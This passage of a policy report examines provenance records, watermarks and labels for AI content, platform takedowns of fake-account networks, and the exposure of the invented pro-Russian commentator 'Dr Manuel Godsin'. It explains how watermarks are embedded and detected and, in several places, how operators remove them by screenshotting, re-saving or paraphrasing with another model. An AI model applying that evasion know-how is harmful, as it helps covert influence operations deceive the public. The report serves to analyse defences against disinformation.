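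The number of teachers needed is another constraint. The Bihar course used 50 teachers for about 6,800 students. At that ratio, teaching a million students in four months would take about 7,400. The Wire's *Can media literacy help battle misinformation* also lists a lack of dedicated funding, poor teacher training and the absence of a coordinated policy. Some politicians may not want the course because they benefit from misinformation.

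A chatbot could talk to millions of adults at once, but only if they agreed to talk, and very few did when Chen and colleagues advertised paid conversations. People attached to a false belief may be even less willing to debate it.

A single message takes less effort than a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, one tailored reply had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. A fact-checker could post such a reply under a false claim, where other readers would also see it. But the replies in the experiment addressed reasons that each participant had just written down, and most people who believe a false story never explain why in public.

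## Provenance records, watermarks and labels

Few people can now tell whether AI made an image or an article just by looking at it, so technology companies have built tools that supply this information. A provenance record is signed data that accompanies a file, while a watermark is hidden in the content itself. A platform can check for either and show its users a label, such as "AI-generated". These tools show how content was made, but influence operations mainly hide who is speaking, so they could evade the tools even if the tools worked perfectly.

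### One photograph, from camera to viewer

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations, AI companies and social media platforms. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials. Suppose a newspaper photographer uses a camera that supports the standard to photograph voters queuing outside a flooded polling station.

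1. Capture. The camera's software writes down some facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. C2PA calls these facts assertions. If an AI model had generated the picture, the AI company's software would write an assertion to that effect.
2. Hashing. The software runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel would produce a completely different string, so the hash ties the record to this exact image.
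3. Signing. The software combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. A certificate identifies the signer. C2PA (2025) chose to build on existing technology, and this is the same type of certificate that websites use. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera stores in the file.
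4. Editing. The newspaper's picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, so the original hash no longer matches. When she exports the new version, her software adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the changes and a link to the first manifest. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant points such as this one.
5. Upload. The newspaper posts the photograph on a social media platform, which compresses it to save space. The platform can carry the record forward, adding a manifest for its own changes, or it can discard the record.
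6. Display. If the platform has read the record, it can put a label on the photograph or an icon that opens its history.
7. Reading. A viewer who wants to check the record can open the file in a verification tool. The tool recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and the signer's certificate.

If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. She can be less sure of the earlier steps, because the first hash was computed from the uncropped photograph, which she doesn't have. She has to trust the editing software's record of what changed.

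She also has to trust the newspaper about what the photograph shows. The queue may have formed before the flood, or at a different polling station. A photograph of the Bandera event in Peru could have had flawless credentials that contained no information about the Russian operators who claimed to have arranged it.

Viewers can't conclude anything from a missing record, because many cameras don't create one and records are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove or break a record. OpenAI's public verification tool therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no signal.

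### Watermarks in images

A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive some of the changes that destroy a provenance record. The most widely used system is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a program called an encoder, which makes tiny, invisible changes to a finished image, and a matching decoder, which looks for the resulting pattern. Because the encoder runs after the image is generated, it can mark the output of any image generator.

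If someone takes a screenshot of a SynthID image, the signed record disappears but the watermark often remains. The watermark can show that a particular company's AI made or altered the image, but unlike the record, it has no room for a full editing history. OpenAI has added both signed records and watermarks to its images since May 2026.

Checking an image, video or audio file for a SynthID watermark has also become easier. MediaPost's *Google's New-And-Improved Method For Verifying Synthetic Content* (2026) reports that Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector covers output from Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. But it finds only SynthID watermarks and, as the Australian research centre ADM+S points out, can't detect AI content in general. An image from a generator outside the scheme therefore gets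 the same result as a real photograph. EBU Spotlight, from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that people have published tools that they say can remove the watermark.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark uses a language model's choices between words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, the model calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the text fits them.

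Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* uses a version of this idea called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, p. The key and the preceding tokens give it a number, r, between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

Over many choices, the watermark selects each token exactly in proportion to its probability, so it doesn't favour any particular vocabulary. But the selected tokens tend to have high values of r. If the choice is between two equally likely tokens, for example, the watermark always selects the one with the higher r, and that r averages two-thirds, compared with one-half in text without the watermark.

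When only one token is possible, the model outputs it whatever its r value, so it adds nothing to the signal. This is why facts, sums and computer code are harder to watermark than essays. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct word after "Principia".

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose r averages 0.55 across a watermarked text because the model had little choice for many of the tokens. In 50 tokens of unwatermarked text, the average typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.04 by chance, so a score of 0.55 is very weak evidence of a watermark. In 400 tokens it typically strays by about 0.014, and fewer than one in 3,000 unwatermarked texts of that length would reach 0.55.

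OpenAI's tests of its own watermark show the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI set the detector's false-alarm rate at about 1%. Mistral, which also tested its own product, reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token texts with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and says its method beat Google's and OpenAI's.

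Editing removes the signal quickly, as the 17% in Rijo's headline shows. The likely reason is that each token's r depends on both the token and those before it. If the calculation uses the token and the previous four, for example, the token keeps its original r only when all five are unchanged. If a quarter of the tokens are replaced at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so about three-quarters of the signal is lost.

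An operator can also have a second AI model rewrite the text, which will probably remove the watermark, according to The Next Web (2026). The article concludes that watermarking catches honest users but misses people who are trying to evade it. An open-weight model that runs on an ordinary computer could do the rewriting.

Even a correct detection can be hard to interpret. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. An editor who rejected every watermarked article would therefore turn away honest contributors who had used AI to improve their English. She would also reject some articles that had no watermark. If 20 of 1,000 articles had one, a detector that finds 95% of watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of other texts would give 19 correct warnings and about 10 false ones.

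Most readers probably can't check a text for a watermark at present. OpenAI allows only approved researchers and expert organisations to use its text detector. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's watermark in November, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026). One reason for caution is security, since an operator with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until it was no longer flagged, or could try to learn the watermark's pattern and forge it. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists resistance to forgery among the qualities a good text watermark needs.

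| Result of a check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a camera | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption |
| Valid record from an AI company | The company's software made or processed the file | Who used the software, and why |
| Watermark found | One company's model was probably involved | How much it contributed, and who used it |
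| No record or watermark | Nothing | Whether the content came from AI, a camera or a person |

### Where the signals disappear

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested what platforms do with provenance records. The newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms using default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told users that the video might not be real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. Google and Meta, which own several large platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

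That test used only one video, but larger tests also found widespread failures. In an audit published that same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

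Most of the platforms had improved by Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Many of the remaining failures came from incompatible systems. Meta's AI tool marked its images with a simple metadata tag designed by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. LinkedIn read C2PA records but ignored the IPTC tag, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't read Google's version of the C2PA record. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised content from two of the three companies, which would explain why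 both scored 67%. If AI companies used both methods, as the IPTC recommends, they could close much of this gap without new technology.

The audits measured how platforms treat content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. An operator can remove the provenance record by taking a screenshot or saving the file in a different way. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the Content Credentials, while right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" removed them. Operators could also choose a generator that adds no provenance records or watermarks. The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark.

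Platforms also ask users to declare AI content, which seems to work badly. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by the company Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. The study flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, and only two of them disclosed it. Some of the flags may be wrong, since software that looks for AI content without a watermark makes mistakes, but false alarms couldn't plausibly account for nearly all of them. If established brands with reputations to protect don't declare their use of AI, covert operators won't either. This year YouTube began automatically labelling some realistic AI content when the uploader hadn't disclosed it, according to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026).

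Open-weight models present a more lasting problem, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the watermarks described above. Those watermarks come from software that the user then controls, not from the model's weights. SynthID marks an image after the model has made it, and the text methods work in the software that chooses each token. CopyCop, which runs its own modified models, has no reason to add a watermark.

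### What labels do to viewers

Labeling an argument as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In an experiment that Gallegos and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

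This is reasonable behaviour, because an argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Origin does matter for a picture offered as evidence, because a photograph of a burning ballot box gives viewers no reason to think the fire happened if AI generated it. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage in which labels did inform people that content was fake. A label is therefore likely to be more useful on a fabricated video than on a comment about electricity prices.

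Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. In another *PNAS Nexus* paper, from 2024, Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or human-written. Labelling a headline false had an effect about three times as large. A newsroom that disclosed its use of AI could therefore lose trust that an influence operator would keep by disclosing nothing.

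Content without a label may even gain credibility. In a 2020 study by Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, participants who saw fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than participants who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. They tested warnings about falsehood, so AI labels may have a weaker effect or none.

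It can be reasonable for viewers to trust unlabelled images somewhat more once a platform starts labelling AI content. Suppose AI made 30 of every 100 images in a feed, and the platform labels 20 of them. AI then made only 10 of the 80 unlabelled images, or 12.5%, down from 30% before labelling. But an operator can remove the signals from its images and benefit from this added trust. The benefit grows as the platform labels more of the honest AI content.

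### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Politicians can exploit the same uncertainty to gain a liar's dividend by claiming that genuine evidence against them is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether this works, and published the results in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by responses that the researchers had invented for the politicians involved.

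When a politician falsely called a written report of a scandal misinformation, their support rose, and the claim worked better than apologising or staying silent. Supporters of both parties responded to it. It mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video, and it didn't reduce their general trust in the media.

The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available. People who have since seen many realistic fakes may more readily believe that an embarrassing video is fake, so video may now offer less protection against the liar's dividend. Repeating the experiments now would be valuable.

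Provenance records could help show that a real recording is authentic, because honest people have a reason to keep them. If a minister claimed that a recording of him taking a bribe was a deepfake, the journalist who filmed him could produce the original file, which her camera had digitally signed at the time. He could still argue that someone had staged the scene, but he would have a harder time blaming AI.

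Provenance records could do harm if people start to expect them for everything. Most genuine footage has no record, including much of what witnesses film on their phones, and a whistleblower might remove one for safety. A politician could then dismiss real evidence by pointing out that it has no record. Bandara described to The Washington Post a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust all photography and video until someone authenticates it.

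### Marking laws in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI companies to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed this year, gave companies extra time for systems already on the market before that date, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). That extension ended on 2 December. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026). Systems that only help with routine editing are exempt, as are some that the law authorises the police to use.

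People and organisations that use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and to label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among those that have agreed to it, according to the Australian technology publication Information Age. The United Nations University notes that the code leaves out text of fewer than 200 tokens. The limit makes technical sense because short texts provide too little evidence for a reliable check, but it excludes most social media posts and comments.

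Companies have interpreted the law differently. Anthropic is adding its text watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company adds a watermark by default only for users in the EU, though business customers elsewhere can switch it on. An Iranian or Russian operator whose connection appears to come from outside the EU may therefore receive unmarked text from ChatGPT.

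Enforcement may also take time. In July, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that common standards were lacking. The standards were still unfinished when the extension ended, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after legislators postponed it from January. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, and applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden disclosures in the content their systems generate, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool.

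From 1 January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to show users the provenance data they find and forbid them from knowingly removing it. Article 50 has no equivalent rule for platforms. The Californian rule addresses the failure that The Washington Post found on all eight platforms, so repeating the newspaper's test after it takes effect would be a good way to see whether it works. Neither law will do much about an operator abroad who runs an open-weight model and does not intend to comply.

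### Which operations these tools could have exposed

Almost all the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed relied mainly on text, and most had ended or were well under way before either company began watermarking text. It is more useful to ask whether today's tools would catch similar operations.

Provenance records, watermarks and labels would do little against the Chinese accounts that complained about American data centres. The accounts' comments were too short for a reliable text watermark. A SynthID check might now identify the AI images in some of their posts, but it would not have shown that the accounts were Chinese, because many Americans also use AI to make political pictures. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Pixiv account labelled most of its cartoons as AI-generated, but the labels revealed nothing about the Chinese operators behind it.

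Several operations didn't depend on AI for the material that deceived people. The International Burke Institute used copied articles, while Dark Clark relied on human researchers and a forged email. Even a perfect AI detector would have missed these parts.

The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines is a more promising case, because its invented journalists submitted long articles that ChatGPT had polished. A 1,000-word article is long enough for a watermark to show up clearly, if ChatGPT chose enough of the words. An editor with access to a detector might then have asked the supposed journalist for a video call. But the watermark would have shown only that AI was used, and many genuine freelancers would have had to explain that too. The EU's labelling rule wouldn't have helped, since it exempts articles that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for.

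A watermark could be more useful to someone investigating a whole network. If a researcher found the same company's watermark in nearly every article on 70 supposedly unrelated news sites, the pattern would be suspicious even though no single article proved anything. The watermark wouldn't show that the articles came from the same customer, because Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately leave user information out of their watermarks. The researcher would still need other evidence to connect the sites, such as shared hosting or identical publication times.

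AI companies have some ability to trace their models' output across the web. Text watermarks could give outsiders a small part of that ability, but only if the companies let them use the detectors.

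## Checks by platforms, newsrooms and election authorities

An operator with finished content still needs accounts to post it or an outlet to publish it. The people who run platforms and newsrooms can ask who is behind a text without having to work out whether AI wrote it.

### How platforms find fake networks

Automated systems remove most fake accounts without an investigation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the EU that it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last three months of 2025. Most of these accounts probably had nothing to do with politics. In the second half of that year, Meta removed one covert network that targeted the European Economic Area.

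Meta's investigators handle these networks under a rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which means accounts working together under false identities to mislead people. The rule applies whatever the accounts post, so Meta can use it even when their posts are true.

An investigation starts with a lead, such as an automated alert or a tip from another company. Investigators then look for what supposedly unrelated accounts have in common. The links may be technical, such as shared devices, internet addresses and login patterns, or behavioural, such as repeatedly commenting on the same posts. Each link can reveal more accounts.

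Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook accounts and Pages. A small group of "creators", including an invented American political scientist, wrote the posts, and a larger group of "amplifiers" liked and shared them. The operators hid their location, but Meta connected the accounts through their infrastructure and behaviour. About 41,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but Meta saw almost no engagement from real communities, so many followers may have been fake or inattentive.

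The operators soon came back with new accounts, but the removal had made their operation cruder. They now mostly posted comments and didn't bother with elaborate personas.

AI does not seem to have defeated this kind of detection so far. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI, and Meta says it found them all through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. This evidence is limited, because a network that escaped these methods would not be in the report. But the methods will probably keep working for a while, because a language model can vary the writing style across a thousand accounts but can't give each account its own phone and a believable login history.

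### What removal achieves

The best evidence that removing accounts reduces the reach of misinformation comes from accounts run by real people rather than covert operators. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards. According to UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024), the panel included about 600 "super sharers" of misinformation, and their number fell by more than half.

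Fake accounts are easier to replace than people with loyal followers. In tests since 2019 for the NATO-accredited centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues have bought fake likes, comments and followers for harmless posts. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered their orders in late 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Five weeks later, platforms had removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024.

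| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still visible after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, so posts that the accounts had made look popular would have kept looking popular.

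The accounts are also very cheap, at about 1.3 euro cents each on X and 7.2 on TikTok. If 82% of the X accounts disappear within five weeks, an operator pays about 7.2 cents for each one that remains (1.3 ÷ 0.18). On TikTok, which removed only 4%, each remaining account costs 7.5 cents. X's much stricter enforcement therefore only raised the cost per remaining account to about TikTok's level. The calculation leaves out the labour of building a persona, which is an operator's biggest loss when an account is removed.

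*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) simulated removing the worst accounts first, using 178 coordinated accounts that had retweeted misleading posts 237 times. Removing the 31 accounts that had done so more than once would eliminate 90 of those retweets, or 38%. The other 147 retweets came from 147 different accounts. A platform would also need to know which posts were misleading before it could choose which accounts to remove, so looking for coordination is usually more practical.

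The effect of a takedown depends on how influential the accounts were. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) used a model of how posts spread to estimate the potential influence of coordinated accounts. It was low in a British data set, but in several other campaigns the coordinated accounts were at least as well placed to spread content as the most central accounts in the network.

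Years of removals have not stopped Doppelganger, a Russian operation that researchers exposed in 2022 and that is best known for copying the websites of real newspapers. Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* reports that a group of organisations found 1,366 of its accounts on X in June 2024, and that X had suspended only about half by early September. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, also found that the campaign was persisting on X despite countermeasures. Meta says it now blocks most of the operation's advertisements before anyone sees them, but concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The organisations behind Doppelganger have branched out into smaller campaigns in Armenia, Moldova and the United States.

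### Less for outsiders to check

Outside researchers used to be able to test more of these claims. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The researchers found that 84% of the tweets had no likes. Renée DiResta, who helped lead this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes it in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*.

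X, formerly Twitter, has since cut staff and ended free access to its data. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that X had reduced its trust and safety staff by about 30%. DiResta cites reporting from around the same time that X had largely withdrawn from the industry's arrangements for sharing information about influence networks. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) found that X was slow to act even when Meta had published the names of suspicious accounts. The observatory closed that year, under political pressure, according to DiResta.

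X has stopped showing which app sent a post, so researchers can no longer use that information to detect coordinated accounts there. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) found that operators often ran many accounts through the same apps, some of which had disguised names. Including app information improved detection modestly but consistently.

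In August 2026, X announced its first public takedown in years. According to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026), the company had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not say how many people saw those posts or what the other 199,800 accounts did. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. DiResta complains that politicians nevertheless described all 200,000 accounts as manufacturing opposition to data centres.

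Meta has kept more of the old system. It still publishes technical indicators and lets vetted researchers study the content of networks it has removed. But Meta (2026) lists quarterly threat reports up to May 2025 and only two in the following twelve months. The company also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists used to track public posts, in August 2024. TikTok had poor results in the study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues but was the only platform that engaged with the findings.

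EU law now gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could also make fake accounts harder to open. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tried to register accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube didn't require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs.

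Checking every user's passport would stop many more fake accounts, but it would also expose people who need anonymity. Chinese operators have posed as American officials to frighten dissidents abroad, and a leaked list of the real names behind dissident accounts would be very useful to them. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia suggest graduated identity checks, with stricter ones only where the risk is high.

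Platforms can start by checking political advertisers. Meta wants verified advertisers to account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. But revenue is a poor guide to influence operations because they spend so little. A Russian network that targeted several African countries spent only about $7,000 on Meta's platforms. Ready-made advertising accounts are also for sale. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought some for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and their campaigns got 206,234 views for €130.

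Proof of personhood tries to limit fake accounts without revealing names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed one version in 2024, which they called personhood credentials:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The issuer gives that person a digital credential, which stays on their phone.
3. When they join a platform, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one.
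4. The phone also creates a code that is always the same for that person on that platform but different everywhere else. The platform can therefore refuse a second account, but can't connect the person's accounts on different sites.

This would hurt operators who run thousands of accounts with a small staff. The Chinese unit that reported 300 operators in one province could still open 300 accounts on each platform and rent credentials from people who need money. Meta's investigators already find operations that outsource work to freelancers and buy accounts from account farms. A credential also can't stop its holder from lying about who they work for.

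The first step, issuing the credential, is the hardest to do fairly. Requiring government papers excludes people who have none, and a dissident may not trust their government to issue a credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting this data.

A lighter check is to show where an account's managers are. Facebook does this for many Pages. One Page in the Trolling Stone operation claimed to have an editorial office in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Readers could see the contradiction without learning anyone's name. But operators can disguise their location with proxies, and few readers are likely to look at the listing.

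### Dr Manuel Godsin

These platform checks do not protect a newspaper that accepts an article by email. The operation that OpenAI called No Bell placed dozens of articles in African news outlets under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. His author biographies listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, a master's degree in International Crisis Management from the University of Oslo, several books and a post at the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies.

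Meta found the operation's network of Facebook Pages, which posed as local African news sources, and told OpenAI. OpenAI then identified a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing posts for the Pages and long articles that appeared under Godsin's name. The user sometimes pasted in feedback in Russian, attributed to a manager. They also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. In one article on a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the text garbled.

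OpenAI found no record of Godsin in Norway's national research database or the University of Bergen's library. His photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg on a Russian networking site for lawyers.

Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) reports that Code for Africa, a network of investigators and technologists, searched further. The University of Oslo said it had no programme in International Crisis Management and no record of a student called Godsin. The investigators could not trace his books. A Sudanese organisation used the name of his institute, but its email address didn't work. Its website gave 2022 as the founding date but dated from 2025.

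OpenAI had found 53 articles with Godsin's name. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them, which had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Outlets belonging to Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group, accounted for 45 of those 77 appearances. Microsoft's news portal, MSN, carried at least nine of the group's Godsin articles.

One story, published on 25 September 2025, claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The Sunday Independent retracted it eight days later. By then, a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had made a video about it, and users had shared the story on a large Nigerian forum.

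ChatGPT made the articles easier to write, but the Godsin persona may be older than the network Meta removed. Meta dates that network to August 2025, but the Sunday Independent and its sister site IOL published a Godsin article in September 2024.

Godsin was not unusual. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), written with Code for Africa, identified 44 invented or probably invented reporters and experts who promoted Russian interests, mostly in African media. Their work or quotations appeared on 138 websites. Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* described an earlier case, in which a supposed expert used photographs of Jean Claude Sendeoli, a teacher and football referee from the Central African Republic who had died in 2020.

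### What an editor could check

Most of the searches that exposed Godsin were free and needed no special access. An editor could have run them before publishing Godsin's first article.

| Check | Result in Godsin's case | How an operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Search research databases and ask the university | No thesis, no student, no such programme | Borrow the name of a real scholar |
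| Search for the author's photograph | A law student in St Petersburg | Use a new AI-generated face |
| Write to the author's employer | Email address did not work | Set up a working address and website |
| Ask for a video call | No outlet is known to have tried | Hire an actor or use face-swapping software |
| Ask who paid for the article | At least one site had run an article as partner content | Lie, or pay through a middleman |

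No check is conclusive. A genuine scholar may be missing from a database, so the university's own answer was better evidence than OpenAI's failed search. An editor can expose a borrowed name by contacting the real person through an independently found address. Video calls are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI banned a likely Chinese user who had asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video, as part of an operation that drafted fake consulting offers to Americans. But an operator would have to pass several checks at once for every persona.

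The same checks might have exposed the invented journalists in Bogus Bylines, but they would have been less useful against Dark Clark, which hired real researchers.

If checking each new contributor takes 45 minutes, an outlet with ten new contributors a month would spend about one working day a month on checks. That is little for a national newspaper but a lot for a site with two editors, especially when it could publish a free, fluent article immediately. Sbu Ngalwa of The African Editors Forum says newsrooms have become smaller and work under more pressure, which he considers a reason to insist on fact-checking. Small outlets could share the work. Checking Godsin separately would have taken the 27 sites about 20 hours in total, whereas one check recorded in a shared register could have warned them all.

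Editors would also need an exception for real people in danger. A reporter in exile may have to write under a false name, but she can prove who she is to one editor in confidence.

Verification only helps if the outlet is willing to check. ADF Magazine's *Russian Influence Campaign in Africa Uses Ghost Reporters* (2025) describes middlemen who paid to place articles in African publications. The South African, a news site, ran an article by Godsin, an apparently invented writer, as partner content under its campaign manager's name. It later removed the article and promised tighter control of paid material. Independent Media had published other apparently invented writers before Godsin, and Code for Africa left open whether these outlets were victims or willing participants. Vanguard, which reported the investigation, had also published Godsin and removed his articles only after the investigators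 contacted it.

### Government units that expose operations

Governments can sometimes connect evidence that no platform or newspaper has. In 2021, France created VIGINUM, a unit that detects foreign interference online. It answers to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and works from publicly available posts, and an ethics and scientific committee oversees it. A decree limits it to campaigns that involve a foreign actor, spread claims artificially on a large scale, are plainly inaccurate or misleading, and threaten France's fundamental interests. VIGINUM can't order a platform to delete anything.

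VIGINUM works mainly by publishing its findings. In May 2025, it described 77 operations by Storm-1516, the Russian network also known as CopyCop, in enough detail for others to check its reasoning. The legal definition VIGINUM uses fits that network's fabrications well, but fits less well when an invented speaker says something true, unless "misleading" covers a lie about who is speaking.

The United States has closed or cut most of its equivalents. The Global Engagement Center, the State Department's unit for countering foreign propaganda, lost its mandate in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced that other offices would absorb the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

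In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Donald Trump. County election officials quickly said it was fake, because they knew what their own ballots and envelopes looked like. The next day, federal agencies said that Russians had made it. The county could correct the claim without federal help, but it could not have identified who made the video.

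There were signs of a partial return in 2026. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, praised X's August takedown as a shift towards exposure. DiResta reports that a department contractor then advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and coordinated campaigns, though advertising for staff is only an early step towards a working unit.

### The censorship objection

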